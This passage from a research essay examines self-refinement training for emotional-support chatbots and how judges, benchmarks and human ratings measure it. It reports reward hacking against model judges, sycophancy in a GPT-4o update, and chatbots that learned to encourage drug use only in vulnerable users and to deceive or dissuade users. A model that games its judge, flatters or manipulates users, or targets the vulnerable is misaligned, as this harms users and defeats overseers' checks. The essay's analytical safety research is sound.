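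A judge that has committed to its own answer in this way accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake. If it works independently, its false-positive rate can't be higher than its own error rate on the problems the model got wrong, which Zhou puts at 0.07. Zhou also tried a stricter version as the training reward, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer. This judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The safeguard prevented reward hacking, but the model's accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly the same.

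Committing to its own solution first helps only if the judge can solve the problem. In a programming test, Zhou had judges pick from 16 candidate programs and measured how far their approval exceeded the programs' actual success rate. Committing first reduced that gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but raised it from 0.588 to 0.637 for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

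Reward hacking was also not inevitable. When Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with Gemma-3-12B, the judge's pass rate rose significantly in three of five runs.

### Recording the need before seeing the answers

Zhou leaves open-ended answers to future work and suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric instead of a solution. For unstated needs, the procedure might look like this:

1. A judge model reads only the conversation. It writes down what the user most likely needs, how confident it is, and what an answer would have to do to meet that need.
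2. The program saves this record, then shows the judge the original and refined answers in random order, without saying which is which.
3. The judge picks the answer that better meets the recorded need. The program discards the pair if the judge had little confidence in its reading or if neither answer meets the need.

For the man with the absent sister, the record might be that he wants her to share the care, and that an answer should give him a way to raise this with her. The refined answer about one fixed weekend a month would pass, but an answer that praised him as a devoted son would fail, however warm it was. Without the record, a judge could read the praise first and then decide that he needed recognition.

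But this protects against fewer mistakes here than in mathematics. The limit on false positives depends on how accurate the judge is when the answer is wrong. Suppose the same model refines and judges, and it always interprets the landlord message as a wish for comfort. The refined answer is then wrong for the half of tenants who need legal facts or practical help. The judge has recorded the wrong need for all of them, so it accepts every wrong answer and its false-positive rate is 1.

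A different judge model would help only if it made different mistakes. Evidence from outside the models would be better, such as the user's next message or a note the user wrote beforehand about what they hoped to get from the conversation. Such notes would be expensive to collect, and some people discover what they need only by talking.

A record can also be too generic to rule anything out. Swapping records between conversations, as in the control with shuffled notes, would show whether the records affect the judge's choices.

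### Why unstated needs are easy to fake

If the man had asked for three ways to raise the subject with his sister and received two, he could point out that one was missing. When he has not asked for anything, he has no request to check the answer against. He can judge only whether the answer feels right, and an answer that isn't useful can still feel right.

A chatbot can produce that feeling by agreeing with him. "Your sister is being selfish" sounds as if the chatbot understands his situation, but it has heard only his side, and the remark may make it harder for him to get her help. Warmth or a question that keeps him talking can have the same effect. A good supporter also agrees, shows warmth and asks questions, so neither the man nor a judge model can easily tell real support from an imitation of it.

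People often prefer answers that only seem to meet their needs. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in Science which found that language models were 49% more likely than people to affirm the view of someone asking for advice. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy: telling users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a mistaken belief. Participants who received interpersonal advice from an agreeable chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. They preferred the agreeable models even when the advice was bad.

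### What happened when developers rewarded approval

The models in the next four cases were trained on users' reactions, simulated reactions or deliberately warm rewrites. None was trained on pairs of its own original and refined answers, so the cases apply to self-refinement only by analogy.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and started withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update included several changes, among them an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

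OpenAI's automated tests of the update had looked good, and so had A/B tests, which compare how users react to different versions. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because users liked it, a decision it has since called wrong. The account is useful evidence of how user approval can mislead a developer. It is weaker evidence of what caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

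Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, isolated the effect of rewarding approval more cleanly. At Meta, where the researchers work, users can put a heart emoji, called a Love Reaction, on a chatbot's message. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in how much weight the prediction had. All three were also rewarded for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

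| Weight on predicted Love Reactions | Change in Love Reactions from real users |
|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

The answers became more positive and bubbly, and optimising too hard produced needless farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. Han and colleagues say in their introduction that they achieved the 28% rise while maintaining helpfulness and safety, but their results do not really support this.

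Across ten earlier models, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of Love Reactions (heart emojis) from real users. Reward hacking still occurred because these reactions are an imperfect sign that an answer helped. A judge that perfectly predicted how users would react to a refined answer would have the same weakness.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied more harmful behaviour with simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about problems such as a temptation to use drugs. One language model played the users and rated the replies. The chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was trained in repeated rounds on replies labelled good or bad. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use.

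The researchers then changed the setup so that only 2% of users rewarded such replies. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from background details and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This is a concern for any method that aims to personalise replies. A model that can infer from a few details that a user wants a plan can also infer that a user will welcome flattery, and the reward determines which inference it uses.

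Williams and colleagues also asked trained chatbots to write out their reasoning before replying. In this reasoning, the chatbots almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. This suggests that M1's notes about a user's needs would be a poor check on its refined answers, because M1 could come to write notes that justify whatever the training had rewarded.

### Warmth and accuracy

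The closest analogy is Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies to sound warmer without changing their content, then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewrites. Ye and colleagues' supervised loss also trains a model to imitate rewrites, although their refinement prompt asks for more than warmth. The results below come from the version in Nature, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026).

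The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on all four sets of questions. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. (The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which is more than any of these averages, so it may refer to particular models or conditions.) The average increase was 7.4 points for plain questions and 11.9 when the user also expressed sadness. When users stated a mistaken belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

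General damage from fine-tuning does not seem to explain this. Apart from one drop by Llama-8B, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the models on cold, concise rewrites of the same replies. The cold models' error rates rose by at most 3 points, fell by as much as 13, and were consistently lower than those of the warm models. Prompting models to be warm had an effect similar to that of warmth training, but smaller and less consistent.

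The study doesn't show that every way of making a model warmer has this effect. But its warm models did particularly badly when sad users stated mistaken beliefs, so other warm models should be tested on that combination. TruthfulQA doesn't include it, and LLaMA's small drop on TruthfulQA in the emotional-support study could be chance. A better test would have the man say that his mother's dizzy spells are just old age, and check whether the chatbot corrects him as often when he is upset as when he is calm.

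### Other safeguards and their limits

Separating the author from the judge is cheap, since it only requires a new context for the judge. It worked reasonably well for GPT-3.5's essays. But Zhou's experiment shows that it isn't enough once a model trains on the verdicts, because fresh judges that had played no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers afterwards:

| Judge | False-positive rate before self-play | After |
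|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, same as the trained model | 0.651 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.569 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.568 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.764 | 0.918 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 0.438 | 0.552 |

The table also shows that a stronger judge or several judges together accept fewer wrong answers than the model's own judge but miss many of the same errors. When Zhou used the unanimous verdict of three judges as the training reward, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 0.412 to 0.733. A Qwen3-14B judge that was not part of the reward also accepted more wrong answers.

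Another option is to reward several things at once, as Han and colleagues did with helpfulness and safety. This limits how much a model can gain from pleasing users, but somebody has to choose the weights, and each additional reward model adds its own errors. The emotional-support method has no separate rewards to balance, so the nearest equivalent would be to require that a refined answer pass a check for factual accuracy before it counts as chosen.

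Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, which often reduced the harm. In a travel-booking task, however, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying that a failed booking had succeeded, and the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve scores on safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

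Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, perhaps from skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. Either would suit the emotional-support method, whose refinement prompt could ask for a kind answer that also says what the user may not want to hear. A model could overdo disagreement as well as praise, and nobody yet knows whether either approach would keep it both warm and accurate.

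After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and allow problems with a model's behaviour to block a release even when users' ratings were good. These checks work best on faults that appear in most conversations. Standard sycophancy tests barely detected the harmful chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained, and showed no difference when only 2% of users were vulnerable. If 2% of potential testers were vulnerable, a randomly chosen panel of 50 would have a 36% chance of including none of them.

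Tests with real users have another weakness, because people change what they ask as they learn what a model does well. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model can therefore improve its average score without answering any given message better. Suppose half the messages to a support chatbot are requests for comfort, and the answers to these have an average rating of 0.8. The other half are requests for practical help, and the answers to those average 0.4. The overall average is 0.6. If users ask for practical help less often, until those requests are only 10% of messages, the average rises to 0.76 with no change in the quality of the chatbot's answers.

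## How improvement is measured

"The model got better at meeting unstated needs" could mean that it reads the user's need more accurately, that its answers serve that need better, or that users are better off later. I will call these reading, service and outcome. A model can improve in one without improving in the others. For example, M2 could correctly infer that the man who cares for his mother wants his sister to help, but suggest a wording that starts a quarrel. It could also please him by praising his devotion, but he would still be making the drive alone a month later.

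Evidence that the model has become better at recognizing unstated needs matters most for the argument, because without it, any improvement in how well answers meet those needs might come from better writing. Most published measures are at best evidence of how well answers meet the needs.

### Overlap and diversity scores

BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR score a reply by how closely it resembles what one human supporter wrote, so a good reply in other words can score badly. These scores are indirect evidence of how well a reply meets the user's need, and they give almost no evidence of whether the model identified that need correctly or whether the user was better off afterwards.

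The emotional-support study's own figures show that word overlap is a poor measure of what it aims to improve. Fine-tuning LLaMA into M0 raised BLEU-2 from 11.29 to 18.38, and two rounds of self-refinement added another 1.68. So about four fifths of the total rise came from the stage that left M0 with its stock phrases. BERTScore compares texts through a language model's internal vectors, so a paraphrase can score well. It barely changed between M0 and M2, rising by 0.10 on LLaMA and falling by 0.09 on both Qwen and Mistral.

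Diversity scores are hard to compare between studies. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a Distinct-2 of 21.5 for its system on ESConv, while M2 scores 91.4. The scores probably differ because one group pooled all the answers and the other scored each answer separately. Neither method measures whether answers vary with users' needs, since a model that gave advice at random would score well on both.

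Some later systems add measures based on labels. Zou and colleagues report that their system picks the same support strategy as the human supporter 65.1% of the time, compared with 58.4% for GPT-4o. *EmoTrace* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the emotion its system identifies in the user with annotators' labels and reports 85.2% accuracy. This tests emotion recognition directly, but GPT-4 scored 15.7% in the same comparison and the older GPT-3.5 scored 33.5%, which suggests that a good score depends heavily on learning how these annotators used their labels. A system that recognises a user's emotion may also still fail to identify what the user needs.

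### The students' ratings

Ye and colleagues give priority to human ratings, which they collected for the three LLaMA versions in two ways.

In one evaluation, 50 undergraduates each talked with a randomly assigned model for at least eight turns, then rated it from 1 to 5 on coherence, understanding, empathy, informativeness, helpfulness, engagement and overall quality. They rated understanding by whether the supporter had grasped "your emotions and needs", and helpfulness by whether it had addressed them. The students were judging their own needs, which no outside judge can do as well. Average ratings rose in both rounds, most noticeably for engagement, helpfulness and informativeness. The ratings are useful evidence of how well the models met users' needs, but weaker evidence of how well they inferred unstated ones, because people can feel understood by a chatbot that merely agrees with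 them.

In the other evaluation, four graduate students each talked with two models at once for at least ten turns. Both models answered every message, the student picked the better answer or declared a tie, and the winning answer became part of the conversation. M1 and M2 both won significantly more often than M0. The students were judging answers to their own messages, so this is the study's best evidence of how well the models serve users. However, each model continues a conversation partly written by the other, so a good answer from M2 may make M0's next turn easier.

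How much such votes show depends on how many there are. Suppose M2 won 60 of 100 comparisons. With $\hat{p} = 0.6$, $n = 100$ and $z = 1.96$, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives the range of true win rates that fit this result:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The range is about 50% to 69%, so M2 might be much better than M0 or hardly better at all. With 240 wins in 400, the range narrows to between 55% and 65%.

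The formula assumes independent votes, but ten votes from one conversation are not independent. If votes within a conversation have a correlation of 0.2, 100 votes from ten conversations carry as much information as $100 / (1 + 9 \times 0.2)$, or about 36, independent votes. The range is then 44% to 74%. Collecting more votes from the same four students would not show whether other students would agree with them.

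It is also unclear whether each undergraduate rated one model or all three. If each rated one, every model had about 17 ratings. Assuming a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two models' average ratings would have a standard error of 0.34, so a difference smaller than about 0.7 could be due to chance.

Ye and colleagues did not calculate inter-rater reliability, a measure of how far raters agree, and say that the number of participants made it impractical. Standard statistics can handle many raters, so the obstacle was presumably that each student rated only their own conversation. Other students could have rated the transcripts too. Some disagreement would be natural, because an outsider doesn't know what the user needed, but without an estimate of agreement nobody can tell how much of a score is noise.

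The study also never checks whether the model's inferences about users were right. The undergraduates knew their own moods, personalities and intentions, so the researchers could have had the model write out its usual notes after each conversation and asked the student to mark the mistakes. That would have tested the argument's second premise directly and taken a few minutes per person.

### GPT-4o as the judge

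Ye and colleagues also had GPT-4o score the models' replies to 100 conversations sampled from the ESConv test set:

| Aspect | M0 | M1 | M2 | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 4.28 | 4.84 | 4.54 | 0.55 |
| Understanding | 3.08 | 3.42 | 3.56 | 0.76 |
| Empathy | 2.56 | 3.32 | 3.42 | 0.62 |
| Engagement | 2.78 | 3.48 | 3.54 | 0.67 |
| Informativeness | 2.94 | 3.34 | 3.42 | 0.47 |
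| Helpfulness | 2.72 | 3.16 | 3.22 | 0.61 |
| Overall | 2.62 | 3.08 | 3.22 | 0.57 |

The overall score rose by 0.46 in the first round and 0.14 in the second. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two averages of 100 scores each would have a standard error of about 0.14. The first rise would then be unlikely to be chance, but the second could easily be. Ye and colleagues attribute the second-round fall in coherence to greater diversity but don't test that explanation.

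GPT-4o's overall scores have a correlation of 0.57 with people's scores, which the paper calls strong, but they account for about a third of the variation in people's scores. It is also unclear what the correlations compare, because the undergraduates rated their own whole conversations, while GPT-4o rated single replies to other people's messages.

The students found M0 strong on empathy, but empathy was its lowest score from GPT-4o, the judge. The judge's instructions probably explain this, since they include marking a reply down for overusing clichés and give "I'm sorry you feel that way" as an example, which is very close to M0's usual opening. Empathy then showed the largest gain of any aspect, 0.86 points by M2, while understanding gained 0.48. Part of the improvement may therefore come from dropping phrases that the judge was instructed to penalise.

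The same researchers wrote the judge's instructions and the refinement prompt, and the two overlap in other ways. Both list the same eight support strategies. Both also favour brevity: the refinement prompt asks for a "short!!!" response, and the judge's instructions limit the overall score to 2 for any reply longer than 40 words or two sentences. Training a model to satisfy the refinement prompt therefore gives it an advantage with the judge, whether or not its replies help users more. The length rule probably doesn't explain M2's lead over M0, because M0's replies were already short, but it matters more in comparisons with wordier models. GPT-4o may also give higher scores to replies in the style of the GPT-4 answers that replaced some of the refined ones in training.

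Another rule caps the overall score at 1 for any reply with "unqualified medical/legal advice", which could penalise a model for correctly reading what a user needs. A tenant who wants to know whether the landlord's notice is valid needs a legal fact, and a model that supplied it might get the lowest score.

### One reply under every measure

A conversation that Ye and colleagues print in full shows how far these measures can diverge. A student who wants to drop out calls research "too painful and lonely". M2 responds that "quitting isn't an option yet" and that hard times will lead to growth, and the student replies, "You are right."

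M2 has assumed that the student would be better off staying. It doesn't ask how serious the wish to leave is, and it doesn't mention the loneliness. The student may have wanted encouragement, or may have decided to leave weeks ago and be dreading the conversation with the supervisor. Here is how the reply would probably fare:

| Measure | Probable result | What the result is evidence about |
|---|---|---|
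| BLEU-2 | Higher if a human supporter also urged perseverance | Resemblance to one supporter |
| Distinct-2 within the reply | 100%, as no two-word sequence repeats | Wording |
| GPT-4o's overall score | At most 2, if it applies the length rule | Service, by a general standard |
| Student's rating after the chat | Probably good | Service, as it felt at the time |
| Check against a need recorded beforehand | Good or very bad, depending on the record | Reading and service |
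| Student's report months later | Unknown | Outcome |

GPT-4o's instructions limit the overall score to 2 for invalidating language. But the reply has 45 words in four sentences, so the length rule would also limit it to 2, even if GPT-4o thought the advice was excellent. Every reply M2 gives in this conversation after its greeting has more than two sentences, so none of them could reach M0's average of 2.62 if GPT-4o applied the length rule strictly. M2 averaged 3.22 in the test, so either its replies there were usually shorter or GPT-4o did not apply the rule consistently.

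A user saying "You are right" is also weak evidence that a response helped. In another of the printed conversations, a user tells M2 that he has tried to explain himself to his girlfriend and failed. M2 suggests talking to her again. When he says he has done that too, M2 suggests another calm conversation, and he answers, "You are right." People often agree with a supporter out of politeness or to end the discussion, and politeness may also inflate a rating given a minute later.

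### Benchmarks with hidden needs

A benchmark can test more directly whether a model recognizes an unstated need if its designers write down the need before the model answers. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) does this for 198 conversations. One language model plans each conversation, decides which of the user's messages to test, and writes a scoring rubric before any answer exists. Another model plays the user, and the model under test sees only the conversation. In one example, a user has finished preparing for an event and mentions loading the hatchback after work. An answer passes if it suggests packing the car in reverse order of installation, so that the first things needed come out first, but "Drive safe" fails.

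The benchmark has 624 such tests of three kinds, and Harfi and colleagues ran 16 models on them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7:

| Where the need comes from | Best pass rate | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| One detail early in the conversation | 72.9% | Qwen3.5-397B |
| Several details taken together | 75.4% | GPT-5.5 |
| An earlier detail, after the user says the task is done | 37.2% | GPT-5.5 |

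Fourteen of the 16 models passed fewer than 20% of the tests in the last row. When they failed, they nearly always repeated what they had already delivered or ended with a generic remark. General ability is a poor predictor of performance on these tests. Kimi-K2.6 came close to GPT-5.5 on several coding and mathematics benchmarks but passed only 7.4% of the tests, fewer than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Harfi and colleagues conclude that models have a habit of not volunteering help once a task is over, which training might change.

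All three judges ranked GPT-5.5 first on these last tests, but the size of its lead depended on the judge. On a sample of 50 conversations, it led the next model by 25.5 points with GPT-5.4 as judge, 8.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.0 with Kimi-K2.6. Human raters agreed with GPT-5.4's exact verdict on 29 of the 45 answers with enough ratings to compare, and one side passed an answer that the other failed in only three cases.

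Harfi and colleagues then showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the rubrics for needs that come up after a task is done and had it answer again. People preferred the new answers to the old ones in 80% of 144 comparisons, not counting ties. This is good evidence that users would like such needs met, although the raters were not the users, whose needs GPT-5.4 had invented. It doesn't show whether the model can infer those needs, because the rubrics stated them. Harfi and colleagues suggest training on these pairs, which would resemble the emotional-support method except that the needs would be identified outside the model being trained.

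In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested agents, models that carry out tasks rather than only talk. Each of 205 scenarios pairs a simple request with a requirement the user doesn't mention, such as protecting someone's privacy. The agent can discover this requirement by exploring a simulated environment. The best of 16 models passed 48.3% of the scenarios. This test resembles Li and colleagues' test of AURA more than a support conversation, because the agent can find the missing information itself.

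### Simulated users with known profiles

*EmoHarbor* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), published a year after the same group's study of self-refinement, introduced a better way to test personal support. It uses 100 user profiles based on questionnaires from real people. Each profile covers personality, situation and goals, and the chatbot never sees it. GPT-4o plays the user. After every chatbot reply, it writes the user's private thoughts, feelings and goals, then what the user says aloud. At the end, Qwen3-235B rates the conversation from the user's point of view, with access to the profile and the private thoughts.

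To validate this, they had 50 people discuss a real personal problem with five chatbots and rate each one, which produced 183 usable conversations. Judge models then rated the same conversations with different amounts of information. These are the correlations between Qwen3-235B's ratings and the participants' own:

| Aspect | Conversation only | With profile | With profile and simulated thoughts |
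|---|---|---|---|
| Response suits this user | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Strategy adapts to this user | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Problem resolution | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Mood improvement | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Safety | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

When the judge saw only the conversation, it performed worst on the two aspects that concern personal fit. GPT-4o saw only the conversation when it scored M0, M1 and M2, so its scores are probably least reliable on personal fit, which the study set out to improve. Even when the judge had all the information, the correlations were only moderate.

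Ye and colleagues then had the simulated users talk with 20 models. Qwen3-235B averaged 4.13 out of 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.12, GPT-5 3.77 and GPT-4o 3.50. The group attributes Qwen3-235B's strong result partly to its training in Chinese, the benchmark's main language, but Qwen3-235B was also the judge, and a preference for its own style would have the same effect. Three models specialised in emotional support scored between 1.73 and 3.02. Ye and colleagues note that such models often get promising overlap scores on ESConv, and suspect that they have overfitted to empathetic dialogue. The 20 models do not include M0, M1 or M2, so the group has not published a score for its own training method on this better test. It would probably need an English version of the benchmark first.

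Tests of this kind depend on how closely simulated users behave like real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, rarely showed realistic frustration and gave more positive feedback than people did, so agents succeeded more often with them. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found errors in both directions. Agents succeeded with 30.8% of people in the United States on tasks where they always failed with simulated users, but with only 39.0% of people on tasks where they succeeded with 60% of simulated users. For support, overly cooperative simulators are the greater worry, because a simulated student who says "You are right" too easily would reward M2 for telling real students to stay.

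In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated patients less predictable. They modelled each patient as a network of linked thoughts, emotions, behaviours and circumstances, derived from psychotherapy case reports. For example, anxiety might lead a patient to avoid talking about their struggles, which deepens their isolation. The patient is at first unaware of some links or unwilling to mention them, but these links may surface during the conversation.

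Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulated patients for 15 minutes each and rated the patients' authenticity at 4.60 out of 5, the highest of four simulators. They rated role consistency at 3.87, below the best alternative's 4.47. The researchers point out that looking realistic to a clinician does not show that a simulated patient works like a real one, and they warn against optimising AI systems for a simulator's quirks.

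A tester could use the hidden links to check how well a chatbot reads a patient, by asking it after each conversation what is troubling the patient and comparing its answer with the network. SimAI did not include this test. It used 42 simulated users to test safety in long conversations, where GPT-4o had the highest average risk score and Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest, with Gemini 3 Pro in between.

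None of this work measures how users fare after the conversation. Participants in both studies by Ye and colleagues gave their ratings right after talking, and neither study reports how they felt or what they did later. In EmoHarbor, "mood improvement" refers to mood at the end of the chat. Such ratings may not reflect outcomes, since participants in the Science study of agreeable chatbots preferred chatbots that left them less willing to apologise.

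### A test that could isolate need inference

A better test would compare a model trained with the full procedure to one trained on general refinements, the control that the emotional-support study lacks. It would also include two baselines with no further training, one in which M0 answers directly and one in which M0 writes its notes and refines its answer before replying. Comparing the trained model with the second baseline would show what training adds, which may be only the time saved by not writing notes. All the prompts should contain the same number of worked examples. When Li and colleagues removed the examples from AURA's prompt, its advantage from inferring intent fell from 0.163 to 0.035 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

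The cheap part of the test would use pairs of simulated users like the two tenants who send the same final message after slightly different conversations. Call the tenant who disputes the notice user 1 and the one who is grieving for the flat user 2, each with a need recorded beforehand. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score of the answer that user $i$ received, judged against the need that user $j$ recorded. Then

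$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{11} - s_{12}) + (s_{22} - s_{21})\big]$$

measures how much better the answers fit the right person than the wrong one. If general refinement makes every answer clearer and lifts all four scores from 3 to 4, $D$ stays at 0. If a model gives the first tenant law and the second comfort, the answers might score 4 against the right need and 2.5 against the wrong one, and $D$ is 1.5. An answer that covers both needs would also have a $D$ of 0, although it might serve both tenants well, so a report should give the average of $s_{11}$ and $s_{22}$ as well.

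The judges should come from model families that wrote neither the answers nor the users' messages. They should score each answer against the recorded need, with no rule about length, and the testers should report answer length separately. At least two people should also score a few hundred of the same answers to measure how well people agree with each other and with the judges.

If the fully trained model had a clearly higher $D$ than the generally refined one, a trial with real people would be worth the expense. Each participant would privately write down what they hoped to get from the conversation, then talk to a randomly assigned model. Afterwards they could amend the note if talking had changed their view of what they needed. They would rate the conversation immediately, then report after a week and after a month on what they did, whether the conversation had helped, and whether they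 would want the same kind of answer again. Random assignment is essential because people tend to seek help at a bad moment and often feel better a month later whatever the model said.

Such a trial would need about 390 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. If 30% of participants fail to send the last report, it would have to recruit about 560 per model, or 1,120 for the two trained models alone. People in acute crisis would need human help instead of a trial, so the results would apply mainly to milder distress. The researchers would also have to compare dropout from the trial between the two groups. If the students who stopped replying were those a chatbot had talked out of leaving, the remaining reports would make its advice look better than it was.
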